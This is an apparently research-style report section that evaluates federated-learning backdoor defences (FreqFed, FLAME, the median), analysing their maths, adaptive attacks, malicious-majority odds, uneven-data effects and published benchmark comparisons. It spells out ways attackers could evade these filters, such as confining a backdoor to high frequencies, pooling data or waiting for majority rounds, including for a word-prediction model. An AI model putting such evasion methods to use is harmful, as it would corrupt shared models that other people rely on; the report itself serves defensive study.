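The neurons in a fully connected layer have no natural order. Swapping two of them, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the network's output, but it moves weights to other positions in the matrix and so changes their frequencies.

In the example with two clients, suppose the second and third weights trade places in both models, giving (4, 2, 3, 1) and (4, 3, 1, 2). Their cosine distance is still 0.10, but the distance after the cut falls from 0.036 to 0.0004. The two clients are now almost indistinguishable to the filter, although what they learned has not changed.

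All the clients start from the same global model, so their weights share one order and the filter treats them consistently. But that order comes from the random weights at the start of training. With a different random start, the server would compare the clients on a different eighth of the information.

Arranging all the weights in one square is also arbitrary. If the CIFAR-10 model's weights fill the square row by row, vertically adjacent weights are about 1,640 positions apart in the original list and often belong to unrelated neurons. The vertical frequencies then depend on the width of the square.

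If the order is close to random, honest and malicious updates will both tend to have about an eighth of their energy in the triangle. The cut then works like a random sample of 337,000 directions. A sample that large preserves the relative distances between updates almost perfectly, so the clusters would be nearly the same without the cut. Shuffling the neurons in the same way for all clients and running the filter again would show whether low frequencies play a special role. Fereidooni and colleagues do not report this test either.

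### The formula in the FreqFed paper

Fereidooni and colleagues' two-dimensional formula isn't orthonormal, because its normalising factors differ from those of the orthonormal version. In their formula, $M$ and $N$ are the dimensions of the matrix, and $k$ and $l$ are the frequencies.

| Factor | Printed | Orthonormal |
|---|---|---|
| $c_1$ for $k=0$ | $\sqrt{2/(MN)}$ | $\sqrt{1/M}$ |
| $c_1$ for $k\ge1$ | $1$ | $\sqrt{2/M}$ |
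| $c_2$ for $l=0$ | $\sqrt{2/(MN)}$ | $\sqrt{1/N}$ |
| $c_2$ for $l\ge1$ | $1$ | $\sqrt{2/N}$ |

The printed factors can change the cosine distance, which uniform scaling would not, because they shrink the coefficients with a frequency of zero much more than the rest. In a square matrix with side $s$, a coefficient with a frequency of zero in one direction is too small by a factor of $s/2$ relative to the others, or 820 for a side of 1,640. The coefficient for the overall average has a frequency of zero in both directions, so it is too small by the square of this factor, about 670,000.

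With the printed formula, the server would in effect ignore the average of every row and every column. This affects only about 1,600 of the 337,000 coefficients the server keeps, so the loss would be small if the energy were spread evenly across frequencies. But under the first premise, most of the energy is in the lowest frequencies, so the formula would discard some of the most important coefficients. In the example with four numbers, the average accounts for 25 of the 30 units of energy.

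This is probably a misprint. Standard software usually offers the orthonormal version, and Huang and Yang print the correct factors for the one-dimensional transform. Sheybani and colleagues also describe their DCT as the matrix product that a widely used image-processing library computes. If the experiments used the printed factors, the angles would change even if no frequencies were cut, and the argument about orthogonality would not strictly apply.

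### When the filter misses a model

FreqFed does not clip or add noise, so a poisoned model that passes the filter enters the average at full strength. In the earlier example with eight clients, such a model would have an effect of 1.67 under FreqFed, which clipping would have cut to 0.19.

An attacker can enlarge the high-frequency part of an update without changing any of the distances the filter computes. The attacker could therefore scale up that part, as in model replacement, if the backdoor works through high frequencies.

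Dai and colleagues tested FreqFed against DBA on CIFAR-10 over many rounds, with four malicious clients among the ten in each round. FreqFed caught about 90% of the poisoned updates, but the few that got through were enough to raise the ASR to 60% after some 300 rounds. By the end it was 92.0%, close to the 96.8% without a defence.

The simplified model of repeated attacks from earlier in this report can explain such a result. If each round has four poisoned and six honest updates, and the filter removes 90% of the poisoned ones and none of the honest ones, an average of 0.4 poisoned updates per round get through, or about 6% of the accepted updates. If each update has length 1 and honest training undoes 5% of the movement in each round, the model's movement towards the backdoor levels off at about 0.06/0.05, or 1.2, which is more than the 1.0 that the backdoor needed in the example.

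In another long-running attack, FreqFed detected about 80% of the poisoned updates in the first 100 rounds and fewer later. Dai and colleagues explain that the poisoned models become harder to tell from the honest ones as the backdoor enters the global model. Honest clients then start from a partly backdoored model, and the attacker has less to change.

### Results against known attacks

Fereidooni and colleagues ran their main tests on CIFAR-10, with 30% of the clients malicious, half of each malicious client's data poisoned, and an iid rate of 0.9.

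| Attack | ASR, no attack | ASR, no defence | ASR, FreqFed | MA, no attack | MA, FreqFed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel trigger | 0.0% | 100% | 0.0% | 92.1% | 91.9% |
| 3DFed | 9.9% | 94.6% | 10.4% | 84.3% | 84.1% |
| Natural feature as trigger | 0.0% | 100% | 0.0% | 92.2% | 92.0% |
| Edge-case with PGD | 4.2% | 73.4% | 4.1% | 86.1% | 86.0% |
| Several pixel triggers | 0.0% | 97.6% | 0.0% | 91.7% | 91.5% |
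| DBA | 0.4% | 93.8% | 0.4% | 76.4% | 76.2% |

Under every attack, the ASR with FreqFed was within half a point of that of an unattacked model. The MA was at most 0.2 points lower. The undefended model's ASR and MA under DBA match those in the FLAME paper, which suggests that the two papers used the same setup for this attack. If so, FreqFed removed the small remnant of the backdoor that FLAME probably left.

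These results are better than those of FLAME, which lost more MA under some attacks. They are consistent with the filter removing every poisoned model and keeping enough honest ones. With an iid rate of 0.9, though, the honest models closely resemble one another, which makes poisoned ones easier to filter out. Fereidooni and colleagues also varied the data and report that FreqFed worked even when each client had a single class.

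The other tests used different kinds of data:

- **Word prediction.** On Reddit posts, constrain-and-scale and Neurotoxin both had an ASR of 100% without a defence and 0% with FreqFed, which did not reduce the MA.
- **Speech.** The attackers hid a quiet sound in recordings to fool a model that recognises speakers. The ASR was between 82.2% and 100% without a defence and 0% with FreqFed. The MA fell by at most 1.2 points compared with no attack.
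- **Graphs.** The attackers inserted a small pattern of connections into graphs of proteins and chemical compounds. Across three datasets and five kinds of network, with 49% of the clients malicious, the ASR was between 65.3% and 100% without a defence and 0% with FreqFed. The largest loss of MA was 1.5 points.

Fereidooni and colleagues again confuse two kinds of frequency when they explain the speech result. They say that the trigger lies in the low frequencies of the audio and therefore makes the low frequencies of the weights distinctive, but they don't explain how the pitch of a sound would determine the position of the weights that respond to it.

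In nine untargeted tests of FreqFed with 49% of the clients malicious, the MA never fell more than 0.8 points below its level without an attack.

### Attacks designed for FreqFed

The attacks in the table above don't account for the filter, but an attacker who knows the rule would. Fereidooni and colleagues therefore tested several adaptive attacks. All of them had an ASR of 0% against FreqFed, but some were much harder tests than others.

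The most direct attack is a version of constrain-and-scale whose anomaly term $L_{\text{ano}}$ is the cosine distance between the low frequencies of the attacker's model and those of an honest model. The attackers knew the honest models in one scenario and trained an approximate honest model on their own clean data in the other. In both scenarios, 25% of the clients were malicious. FreqFed reduced the ASR from between 93.8% and 100% to 0%, and the MA on CIFAR-10 was up to 1.5 points lower than without an attack.

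The published results cover only $\alpha=0.7$, which may give the attacker very little incentive to evade the filter. The cosine distance between whole models can be tiny. In an earlier example, it was 0.005 between two local models even though their updates were at right angles. At $\alpha=0.7$, such a distance adds only 0.3 × 0.005 = 0.0015 to the total loss, while a classification loss of 0.10 adds 0.07. The distance term would then have little effect on the attacker's training. The ASR without the defence was as high as 100%, so the attackers could probably have accepted a weaker backdoor in exchange for being harder to detect. A harder test would lower $\alpha$ until the models passed the filter or the backdoor failed.

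The longer version of the paper partly addresses this with an attack that adjusts its constraints automatically. Fereidooni and colleagues state that FreqFed kept the ASR at 0% with 10% to 49% of the clients malicious, even when the attacker knew the defence. But they give no detailed figures for this attack and do not say which measure it constrained.

In another attack, the attacker tries to confine the backdoor to the frequencies that FreqFed ignores. After each pass through the training data, the attacker replaces the model's low-frequency coefficients with those of a clean model, converts the result back into weights and continues training.

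| Dataset | ASR, no defence | ASR, FreqFed | MA, no attack | MA, no defence | MA, FreqFed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.0% | 0.0% | 96.8% | 83.9% | 96.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 85.8% | 85.3% | 85.1% |

The backdoor failed even without a defence, so its ASR of 0% under FreqFed doesn't show whether the filter worked. On MNIST, there is some indirect evidence that it did. The attack lowered the undefended model's MA by 12.9 points, and FreqFed restored nearly all of that loss, presumably by rejecting the damaged models.

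An attacker can sometimes plant a backdoor without changing the low frequencies, although Fereidooni and colleagues conclude otherwise. Suppose the weights in the four-number example belong to four pixels that are black in every ordinary image, and the attacker adds wave 3, (0.271, −0.653, 0.653, −0.271), to those weights. The low-frequency coefficients and the scores of ordinary images don't change. But a trigger that turns the first and third pixels white raises the score for the attacker's label by 0.271 + 0.653 = 0.92. The attacker could multiply the change by a hundred without affecting the low frequencies.

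A deep network is harder to control than this linear classifier, but the method in the test is also crude. It swaps in coefficients from a different model, which may not fit the high-frequency part that the attacker has trained. An attacker could instead remove the low-frequency part from every training step, so that the model never relies on it. If the energy of those steps is spread evenly across frequencies, this would remove an eighth of it. The test shows that one way of hiding a backdoor in the high frequencies failed, but it does not rule out this alternative.

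FreqFed also argues that converting the coefficients back into weights involves approximations, which disturb the low frequencies again and so reveal the attack. But the DCT is exactly reversible, as the paper itself notes, so the only errors should come from rounding, and these are normally far smaller than the differences between honest clients.

In the concentrated attack, all the malicious clients return the same model, or slightly different copies of it, hoping to form the largest cluster. Each honest client held data from a single class, which should have scattered the honest models as much as possible. Without a defence, the ASR was 60.6% when 10% of the clients were malicious and 100% when 30% or more were. FreqFed kept the ASR at 0% with up to 49% malicious clients, whether training began from random weights or a pre-trained model.

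This is the most informative of the adaptive tests, because the attack worked without a defence and targeted a real weakness in the way FreqFed picks its cluster. The honest models stayed together in one cluster even though they were trained on different data. Fereidooni and colleagues suggest that this happened because honest clients all push the model towards the same overall goal, while the attackers add something entirely new. Comparing whole models may also have helped, since the large part that all the models share makes the honest ones look more alike.

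Another test used triggers hidden in particular frequencies of the images. The ASR was at least 91.0% without a defence and 0% with FreqFed. This result doesn't show whether the filter keeps the right frequencies, because the frequencies of an image are unrelated to those of the weights.

### Other rules that use frequencies

Some defences apply the DCT or a similar transform to training data or to the gradients of individual examples. *ProtegoFed* describes one called GraCeFul, which transforms each example's gradient in a language model's output layer and then clusters the examples. Clients can use such methods to clean their own datasets, but a FreqFed server cannot, because the methods need access to the data and the server receives only the finished models.

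Sheybani and colleagues developed ZORRO for split learning, in which each client holds the first and last layers of a model and the server holds the rest. Clients train one after another, so there is no group of models with a common starting point to cluster. Instead, each client scores its new update and the three most recent ones by adding up the absolute values of their low-frequency coefficients, with a slight adjustment in favour of newer models. The client discards the model with the highest score, and the next client continues from the one with the lowest. A cryptographic proof shows that the client did this correctly.

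They tried other measures on the same low frequencies, in a CIFAR-10 test with ten clients, two of them malicious.

| Measure | ASR | MA | Poisoned models removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 80.41% | 70.95% | – |
| Cosine distance | 80.41% | 70.95% | 31.06% |
| Euclidean length | 2.65% | 73.39% | 94.95% |
| Sum of absolute values | 3.16% | 73.51% | 94.66% |

With cosine distance, the measure FreqFed uses, ZORRO did no better than having no defence. This isn't a direct test of FreqFed, because ZORRO scores each update separately instead of looking for clusters. But it does show that the attack was detectable here from the length of the low-frequency part and not from its direction. If ZORRO kept all the frequencies, the Euclidean version would be an ordinary check on the length of the update, because an orthonormal transform preserves length as well as angles. The study varies the distance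 measure and two other settings but not which frequencies are kept, so it doesn't establish whether the frequencies contributed anything.

Huang and Yang propose a rule that doesn't favour the low frequencies. They tracked 50 honest and 50 malicious clients over 400 rounds and found that the energy of stealthy attackers' updates was concentrated in the middle frequencies. They attribute this to attackers imitating honest updates in the low frequencies and avoiding conspicuous noise in the high ones. This finding conflicts with FreqFed's premise, at least for attackers who try to hide. It's hard to say how much of this middle band FreqFed would discard, because Huang and Yang treat the update as one long list and FreqFed uses a matrix.

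Their rule, TASER, is for groups of drones that train together without a server. Each drone scores every frequency by how strongly and consistently it appears in the gradients from the drone's own clean data. It then requests only the highest-scoring coefficients from its neighbours. TASER doesn't try to identify attackers, so a malicious neighbour can still contribute, but only in the frequencies that matter for the main task.

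With 10% of the frequencies kept, the ASR on CIFAR-10 was about 15%, and MA fell by no more than 5%. Keeping 30% let part of the backdoor survive, and keeping 5% damaged the model severely. Huang and Yang do not compare this with keeping the highest-scoring 10% of the individual weights. Their frequencies depend on the order of the weights, as FreqFed's do, so the protection may come from discarding 90% of the update rather than from the transform.

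## When honest clients are outnumbered or spread apart

The median, FLAME and FreqFed all need honest clients to be a majority and to resemble one another. Both conditions must hold among the clients taking part in each round, because none of the rules uses information from earlier rounds. An attacker who controls a fifth of all clients will sometimes control a majority of a small random sample. When data is uneven across clients, honest models can also resemble the attacker's models more than they resemble one another.

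### The chance of a malicious majority

If a share $p$ of all clients is malicious and the server draws $m$ of them at random, the chance that attackers outnumber honest clients in that round is

$$\sum_{k=\lfloor m/2\rfloor+1}^{m}\binom{m}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{m-k}.$$

If 20% of clients are malicious and ten are drawn per round, the chance of drawing six or more attackers, a majority, is 0.64% (0.55% for exactly six and 0.09% for seven or more). The chance of this happening at least once in 100 rounds is $1 - 0.9936^{100}$, or about 47%. Over 1,000 rounds it is almost certain.

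| Malicious share | Clients drawn | Malicious majority in one round | At least once in 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 0.015% | 1.5% |
| 10% | 20 | 0.00007% | 0.007% |
| 20% | 10 | 0.64% | 47% |
| 20% | 20 | 0.056% | 5.5% |
| 20% | 50 | 0.00005% | 0.005% |
| 30% | 10 | 4.7% | 99% |
| 30% | 20 | 1.7% | 82% |
| 30% | 50 | 0.093% | 8.9% |

(The formula assumes a large pool of clients. In a small pool the chances are slightly lower.)

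Drawing more clients per round is very effective when the malicious share is well below half. If 20% of clients are malicious, drawing 50 instead of ten makes a malicious majority about 13,000 times less likely in any one round. At 30%, drawing 50 still leaves a 9% chance of a malicious majority in at least one of 100 rounds.

*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024), a theoretical study of client sampling, guarantees convergence only if the number of malicious clients drawn stays within the aggregation rule's limit in every round. If the server draws only one client per round, any malicious client it draws has full control of the training. The study also derives a sample size large enough to keep the attackers within the limit with a chosen probability.

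### What each rule does in such a round

Suppose six of the ten clients are malicious and all return the same backdoored model $X$.

- **Median.** For every weight, both middle values come from attackers, so the next global model is exactly $X$.
- **FLAME.** A cluster needs at least six of the ten models, and the attackers' six are enough. The server drops every honest model. The attackers also determine the median update length, so clipping leaves their models unchanged. Only the noise remains as a defence.
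- **FreqFed.** The attackers' models form the largest cluster, and the server averages them at full strength.

The attackers don't have to enlarge their updates, because no honest models dilute them. One round can therefore be enough to implant the backdoor, as it was in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' model replacement attack on plain averaging.

The median fails even when attackers are only half of the clients in a round. If five honest clients return values near 1 and five attackers return 100, the median is the midpoint of the two middle values, about 50. FLAME's clipping bound fails in the same way, although its cluster would have to include at least one honest model. When 20% of all clients are malicious, a round's ten clients include five or more attackers 3.3% of the time.

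FreqFed can fail with even fewer attackers. In the earlier example, four out of ten were enough because the honest models had split into two groups, and a draw includes four or more attackers in 12% of rounds. If the honest clients split into $g$ equal clusters, attackers who stay together form the largest cluster once their share exceeds $1/(g+1)$. This threshold is a third of the clients for two honest clusters and 9% for ten.

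Attackers who can count how many of them the server has drawn could train honestly until they are the majority in a round. The threat model of FLAME and FreqFed allows this, and no filter could identify them beforehand. With 20% malicious clients and ten clients per round, they would wait 157 rounds on average. After the attack, honest training would start to erase the backdoor. If it undoes 5% of the remaining change in each round, as in the earlier example, half is left after about 14 rounds. The backdoor might be present for only part of the training, but it is still a problem if clients use the model during that time or the operator releases it then.

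Nguyen and colleagues tested FLAME with changing numbers of clients. The server drew between 60 and 90 clients in each round from a population of 100 that included 25 attackers, and the attack success rate (ASR) was zero every time. But even if all 25 attackers were in a draw of 60, they would make up only about 42% of it, so this test could not produce a malicious majority.

### A sudden failure of FreqFed

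Huang and Yang compared TASER with FreqFed and other defences. They simulated 200 clients, 40 of them malicious, and selected ten at random in each of 100 rounds, so a round could have a malicious majority. Triggered images made up 30% of each malicious client's data. They ran an edge-case attack and PFedBA, which aligns the backdoor's gradient with that of the main task, on CIFAR-10 and on EMNIST, a collection of handwritten letters and digits.

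FreqFed did better than most of the other defences. Krum, Multi-Krum and a rule based on the geometric median were largely ineffective, and clipping with weak noise gave almost no protection. Multi-Metrics did well on CIFAR-10 apart from sudden failures. FreqFed did much better than Multi-Metrics but also had sudden failures. When it selected a cluster with many attackers, the attack success rate rose sharply in the next round.

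Huang and Yang do not say how many attackers were in that cluster. With exactly 40 malicious clients among 200, the chance of drawing six or more is 0.51% in any one round and 40% at least once in 100 rounds, so a malicious majority is a plausible cause. Some poisoned models may also have been clustered with honest ones, because PFedBA is designed to make them look alike and four or more attackers should be drawn in 11 or 12 of the 100 rounds.

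TASER kept the attack success rate (ASR) below 20% throughout. It never selects one group of clients over another, so a single wrong selection can't give the attackers control of the whole round.

### When half of the clients are malicious

Sampling more clients per round doesn't help if attackers make up half of all clients. Nguyen and colleagues tested FLAME on image classification, word prediction and device traffic while raising the poisoned model rate (PMR) from 25% to 60%. When the PMR was below 50%, FLAME's filter accepted only honest models and the attack success rate (ASR) was zero, but above 50% it accepted mostly poisoned models and FLAME failed.

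At exactly 50%, FLAME accepted every model. The minimum cluster size explains this. With 100 clients, a cluster needs 51 models, so neither the 50 honest models nor the 50 poisoned ones can form one alone. If each group is compact, the first candidate large enough contains both. (Nguyen and colleagues give the true negative rate here as 100%. Their own formula, the honest share of the accepted models, would give 50%. The figure they report fits the usual definition, the share of honest models that the filter accepts.)

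In the earlier bridging test, FLAME kept the ASR at zero even though about two-thirds of the accepted models were poisoned, because 120 of the 200 clients were honest. The server takes the clipping bound from all clients, including those it rejects, so the honest clients still limited the length of the poisoned updates. When more than 50% of clients are malicious, FLAME fails because the attackers control the bound as well as the cluster.

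In the image test, the filter still rejected some poisoned models when more than half of the models were poisoned. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the clients' non-iid data, which made the poisoned models differ from one another too. Such differences give little protection against attackers who coordinate, since they can all return the same model.

Fereidooni and colleagues found the same limit for FreqFed. The attack success rate was zero whenever fewer than half the models were poisoned, on images, Reddit posts, device traffic, speech and graphs. They warn that when half or more are poisoned, FreqFed may accept poisoned models, particularly if these form the largest cluster.

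The limit of one half describes where the rules fail completely, but the median weakens well before that. If honest values for a weight are normally distributed and the attackers all send very high values, the shift in the median grows quickly with their share:

| Malicious share | Shift of the median, in standard deviations of the honest values |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.32 |
| 40% | 0.97 |
| 49% | 2.06 |

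The shift is also proportional to the spread of the honest values. If uneven data doubles that spread, attackers with 20% of the clients can move the median twice as far.

### How uneven data hides a poisoned model

If one client has only pictures of ships and another has only pictures of frogs, their updates have less in common than those of two clients with mixed pictures, because each mostly trains the model to recognise its own class. This makes it hard for a filter to detect the extra change that a backdoor requires.

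Suppose every honest update is the sum of a part common to all clients and a part of length $h$ that reflects the client's own data. If these individual parts are at right angles to one another, the squared distance between two honest updates is $h^2+h^2=2h^2$. A poisoned update has both kinds of part plus a backdoor part of length 1 at right angles to the others, so its squared distance from an honest update is $2h^2+1$.

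| Length $h$ of the individual part | Honest to honest | Honest to poisoned | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.08 | 1.08 | 13.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 8 | 9 | 1.1 |

FLAME's cosine distance is roughly proportional to this squared distance when the updates are short and at right angles to the global model. The same holds for FreqFed if the updates' energy is spread evenly over the frequencies. With nearly iid data, the poisoned model is therefore 13.5 times as far from an honest model as another honest model is. With very uneven data, it is only 1.1 times as far, a difference that ordinary variation between clients could easily hide.

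The attackers can do better by pooling their data. Suppose the honest clients have individual parts of length 2, while the pooled data give the attackers a shared part of length 0.5. The squared distance from a poisoned update to an honest one is then $4+0.25+1=5.25$, while the squared distance between two honest updates is 8. Every honest update is therefore closer to the poisoned updates than to any other honest update.

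If six of the ten clients in a round are honest and the four attackers return the same model, FLAME needs two more models to make a cluster of six. It could add the two honest models nearest to the attackers' model. Two-thirds of the accepted models would then be poisoned, up from 40% before filtering, so the filter would have increased the attackers' influence. Clipping would still limit each poisoned update to the length of an honest one.

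The same distances explain why a filter rejects honest clients with rare data. Suppose most honest clients have $h=0.5$, while one has unusual data and $h=2$. Its squared distance from the others is $4+0.25=4.25$, compared with 1.5 for a poisoned update. A filter that removes the most distant model first will remove this client before any attacker. If that happens in every round, the global model never learns from that client's data, much as the median loses rare classes. *DROP* (2025), which proposes another defence, similarly says that when client data are diverse, the server cannot easily tell whether updates differ because of the data or because of an attack.

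### The designers' tests on uneven data

Nguyen and colleagues tested FLAME against the constrain-and-scale attack on uneven data. They varied the share of each client's CIFAR-10 images that came from one designated class.

The ASR was zero at every setting. The filter accepted only honest models when the data were fairly even, but it no longer detected the poisoned models when the data were very uneven, as the example above would suggest. The rest of the rule must have prevented the backdoor in those cases. Main-task accuracy (MA) fell slightly, from 91.9% when 60% of the images came from the designated class to 91.0% at 100%. In a test that drew the class shares from a Dirichlet distribution, FLAME also withstood an edge-case attack with PGD at every level of unevenness, with no loss of MA.

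Nguyen and colleagues attribute the lower MA to stronger noise, which they say FLAME added because some poisoned models had escaped detection. But the noise formula has no term for undetected models. It sets the noise to a fixed multiple (0.001 for images) of the median update length, so the noise increases only if the updates get longer. Uneven data could lengthen them, because training on a single class may move a client's model further from the global one. The filter may also have lowered the MA by rejecting honest models.

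A more serious limitation is that these results come from a single round, when the global model had nearly converged. Nguyen and colleagues note that this is why the filter's mistakes reduce MA so little. Zero ASR after one round also doesn't rule out a backdoor that builds up over several. With 20% malicious clients, as in their standard image test, and every model accepted, the attackers can shift the average by up to $0.2S$ per round, where $S$ is the clipping bound. If $S=1$, the backdoor needs a total shift of 1, and honest training undoes 5% of the accumulated shift each round, the backdoor would first appear in the sixth round.

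Fereidooni and colleagues tested FreqFed against constrain-and-scale on CIFAR-10 down to an iid rate of 0.0, where clients in different groups have no classes in common. They report that the filter still separated poisoned models from honest ones. In a similar test with an untargeted attack, the MA was 77.1% at an iid rate of 0.7 and about 75% at 0.0.

This is a stronger result than FLAME's because the filter itself kept working. It also fits the concentrated attack, where the honest models stayed in one cluster. If they had split into ten equal clusters, one for each class, attackers with only 10% of the clients would have had the largest cluster, since each honest cluster would have held 9%.

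Both papers, however, divide the data fairly regularly. Each class is assigned to one group of clients, so even in the most extreme setting a client shares its class with the rest of its group, and no client has truly rare data. A Dirichlet distribution can produce less regular mixtures, in which some clients have several classes in uneven proportions and others have almost only one.

### Independent tests

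Other researchers have found that uneven data weakens FLAME considerably. *MARS* (2025) tested FLAME against the 3DFed attack on CIFAR-10, using Dirichlet splits in which a smaller parameter means more uneven data. With a parameter of 10, which makes the data nearly iid, FLAME scored 86.09% on CAD, a measure where higher is better. Its score fell to about 30% with parameters between 0.2 and 0.9, which the study calls a complete failure. This test is harder than those in the FLAME paper because 3DFed adapts to the defence it faces.

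The effect was smaller against Neurotoxin. In *Defending the Edge* (2025), FLAME's ASR on CIFAR-10 was 14.73% with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.2 and 9.26% with 0.7. Both studies propose rival defences, which creates some incentive to choose tests in which FLAME does badly.

*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2025) compares existing rules and reaches a similar conclusion. On iid data, the median and FLAME were among the rules that kept accuracy at about 80% or more under attacks that manipulate the clients' models. Every defence did worse on non-iid data, where almost none was robust. FLAME was among the best rules against poisoned training data in both settings, but the leading rules' robustness score fell from about 1.8 on iid data to about 1.6 on non-iid data.

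FLAME can also fail when data is evenly distributed. *BackDFL* (2026), a benchmark for federated learning without a server, includes IBA, an attack that hides its changes in weights that vary little during training. FLAME failed against IBA on CIFAR-10 with iid data. On iid pictures of traffic signs, FLAME held the ASR below 10%, but it failed when those pictures were unevenly distributed. Only two of the benchmark's defences worked in that case.

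Fereidooni and colleagues also regard FLAME's filter as useful mainly for iid data. Three of them had worked on FLAME, so they were not judging it only as competitors.

The most relevant independent evidence on FreqFed comes from Yue, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*. They trained with 30 clients for 100 rounds on three non-iid datasets: movement data from 30 people, pictures of clothing, and CIFAR-10. Their attackers could see all the clients' data. The study measured how much each attack reduced accuracy, not its ASR, so a backdoor that left ordinary accuracy intact would barely affect the results.

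Averaged over the attacks, FreqFed was resilient when between 20% and 50% of the clients were malicious. It did worse in some cases with fewer attackers, and one untargeted attack succeeded when three of the 30 clients (10%) were malicious. Yue and colleagues explain that HDBSCAN is sensitive to the minimum cluster size, and that with few attackers it tends to lower its threshold until the poisoned models join the honest cluster. An operator would have to choose the minimum size without knowing how many attackers to expect.

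FreqFed also failed when the attackers split into two equal groups. One group used Neurotoxin, and the other sent the average honest update with its direction reversed. FreqFed resisted either attack when all the attackers used the same one, but the combination disrupted the clustering and greatly reduced accuracy.

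## Published comparisons of the three rules

To compare the median, FLAME and FreqFed, researchers have to run them against the same attack on the same data. The designers of FLAME and FreqFed each published such a comparison and found their own rule better than the median. Independent tests from 2025 and 2026 are much less favourable to the median and FLAME, but few include FreqFed.

### The designers' comparisons

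Both comparisons use the constrain-and-scale attack, in which the attacker trains a backdoored model to look normal. Both test the rules on Reddit posts, CIFAR-10 images and traffic from household devices.

In the comparison by Nguyen and colleagues, the median and FLAME both reduced the ASR to zero on all three datasets, but FLAME had the higher MA. The gap was negligible on Reddit (22.0% for the median, 22.3% for FLAME) and larger on device traffic (87.7% and 99.8%). On CIFAR-10, the median had an MA of only 50.1%, while FLAME had 91.9%, almost the same as the 92.2% without an attack.

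It's odd that the median lost so much accuracy here, because it usually does well on random splits, and Nguyen and colleagues say that each client had a random set of CIFAR-10 images. In tests by Karimireddy and colleagues, the median lost only 1.1 points on iid digits. CIFAR-10 is harder, but neither of the designers' papers gives the median's accuracy without an attack, so the loss could come from the rule, the attack or both. Nguyen and colleagues also wrote their own versions of the rival defences, so an error in the code is possible.

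Fereidooni and colleagues later tested all three rules with 25% of the clients malicious. With FLAME and FreqFed, the ASR was zero on every dataset. With the median, it was zero on Reddit and CIFAR-10 but 100% on device traffic, where the earlier paper had reported zero. Fereidooni and colleagues don't explain the disagreement, although three of FreqFed's five designers had also worked on FLAME.

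The attacks in the two papers can't have been identical. On device traffic, the undefended model had an MA of 100% under attack in the first paper and 85.4% in the second. On CIFAR-10, the attack lowered MA by 2.4 points in the first paper and by 30.6 in the second. An attack that lowers MA this much is hardly stealthy, so it may have been easier for a filter to catch.

Other rules changed places as well. The two papers have seven rules in common, which gives 21 pairs of ASR figures. Four of these pairs went from one extreme to the other:

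- The median on device traffic went from 0% to 100%.
- FoolsGold, which gives less weight to clients whose updates resemble one another, went from 100% to 0% on both CIFAR-10 and device traffic.
- Auror went from 100% to 0% on CIFAR-10.

A single result of 0% or 100% is weak evidence of how well a rule stops backdoor attacks, because changes in the set-up that neither paper explains were enough to reverse it.

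Fereidooni and colleagues report an ASR of zero on all three datasets for FreqFed, FLAME, FoolsGold and DeepSight (a filter that inspects the clients' models more closely). This contradicts their claim that only FreqFed was effective on all three, though the claim makes more sense if "effective" includes keeping the model accurate. The table shows how many points of MA each of these rules lost compared with an unattacked model.

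| Rule | Reddit | CIFAR-10 | Device traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreqFed | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| FLAME | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| DeepSight | 0.0 | 2.7 | 0.2 |
| FoolsGold | 0.1 | 9.0 | 1.0 |
| Median | 0.5 | 41.5 | 7.1 |

FreqFed lost the least accuracy, but it was practically tied with FLAME against this attack. On CIFAR-10, FreqFed had an MA of 86.5% and FLAME had 85.6%, a difference of 90 images if both used the standard 10,000 test images. The choice of test images alone could easily produce a difference of half a point, and retraining the models would add more variation, for which the comparison includes no figures.

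### Untargeted attacks

The three rules' results differed more when the attackers only wanted to damage the model. Fereidooni and colleagues ran two such attacks with 49% of the clients malicious and an iid rate of 0.7. In label flipping, the attackers train on wrong labels. In the optimised attack, they look for the most damaging model within a limited distance of the honest ones. The figures below are MA.

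| Attack and data | No attack | No defence | Median | FLAME | FreqFed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping, CIFAR-10 | 77.3% | 35.8% | 50.6% | 65.4% | 77.1% |
| Optimised, CIFAR-10 | 77.3% | 10.0% | 44.5% | 68.7% | 77.1% |
| Label flipping, MNIST | 98.6% | 50.8% | 48.6% | 64.1% | 97.8% |
| Optimised, MNIST | 98.6% | 44.5% | 9.8% | 69.3% | 98.3% |
| Label flipping, EMNIST | 81.4% | 13.4% | 57.4% | 61.1% | 81.2% |
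| Optimised, EMNIST | 81.4% | 4.9% | 58.1% | 54.1% | 81.3% |

Of the ten defences in this comparison, only FreqFed kept nearly all of the model's accuracy. The next best was 8 to 33 points behind.

FLAME's results look much worse than in its own paper, where it kept an MA of 91.3% on CIFAR-10 under an untargeted attack, less than a point below normal. That was a different attack, and the paper's image tests generally had 20% malicious clients. With 49% malicious clients, FLAME is at the limit of what it can handle. Its cluster needs at least 51 of the 100 clients' models, and exactly 51 clients are honest. If one honest client's model is too unusual to join the cluster, FLAME can only reach 51 by accepting a malicious one.

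Clipping is also weaker at that point. If all 49 malicious updates are longer than the honest ones, the median length falls between the two longest honest updates, so the server barely clips the honest updates and leaves the malicious ones fairly long. These results help in judging FLAME near its limit, but they don't show how it would perform with 20% malicious clients.

On MNIST, the median was worse than no defence. Under the optimised attack, the model's accuracy was 9.8%, about the same as guessing. Attackers with 49% of the clients can move the median to the edge of the honest clients' values for every weight, about two standard deviations from the centre by the earlier calculation.

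### BackFed's tests over hundreds of rounds

Dao and colleagues built the BackFed benchmark because studies of attacks and defences use such different settings. Depending on the study, the attackers take part in a single round, return every few rounds, or all take part continuously. Studies also differ in how unevenly they divide the data, and some let the malicious clients share one dataset. BackFed includes 14 attacks and 17 defences. The defences include the median and FLAME but not FreqFed.

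The main CIFAR-10 tests used 100 clients, ten of them malicious, and the server drew ten clients at random in each round. The data were uneven across clients, with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5. The model first trained without attackers until it converged, and then for another 300 rounds with the defence in place. The attack lasted 300 rounds, followed by 300 rounds without it. Malicious clients drawn by the server trained with 20 poisoned images in every batch of 64.

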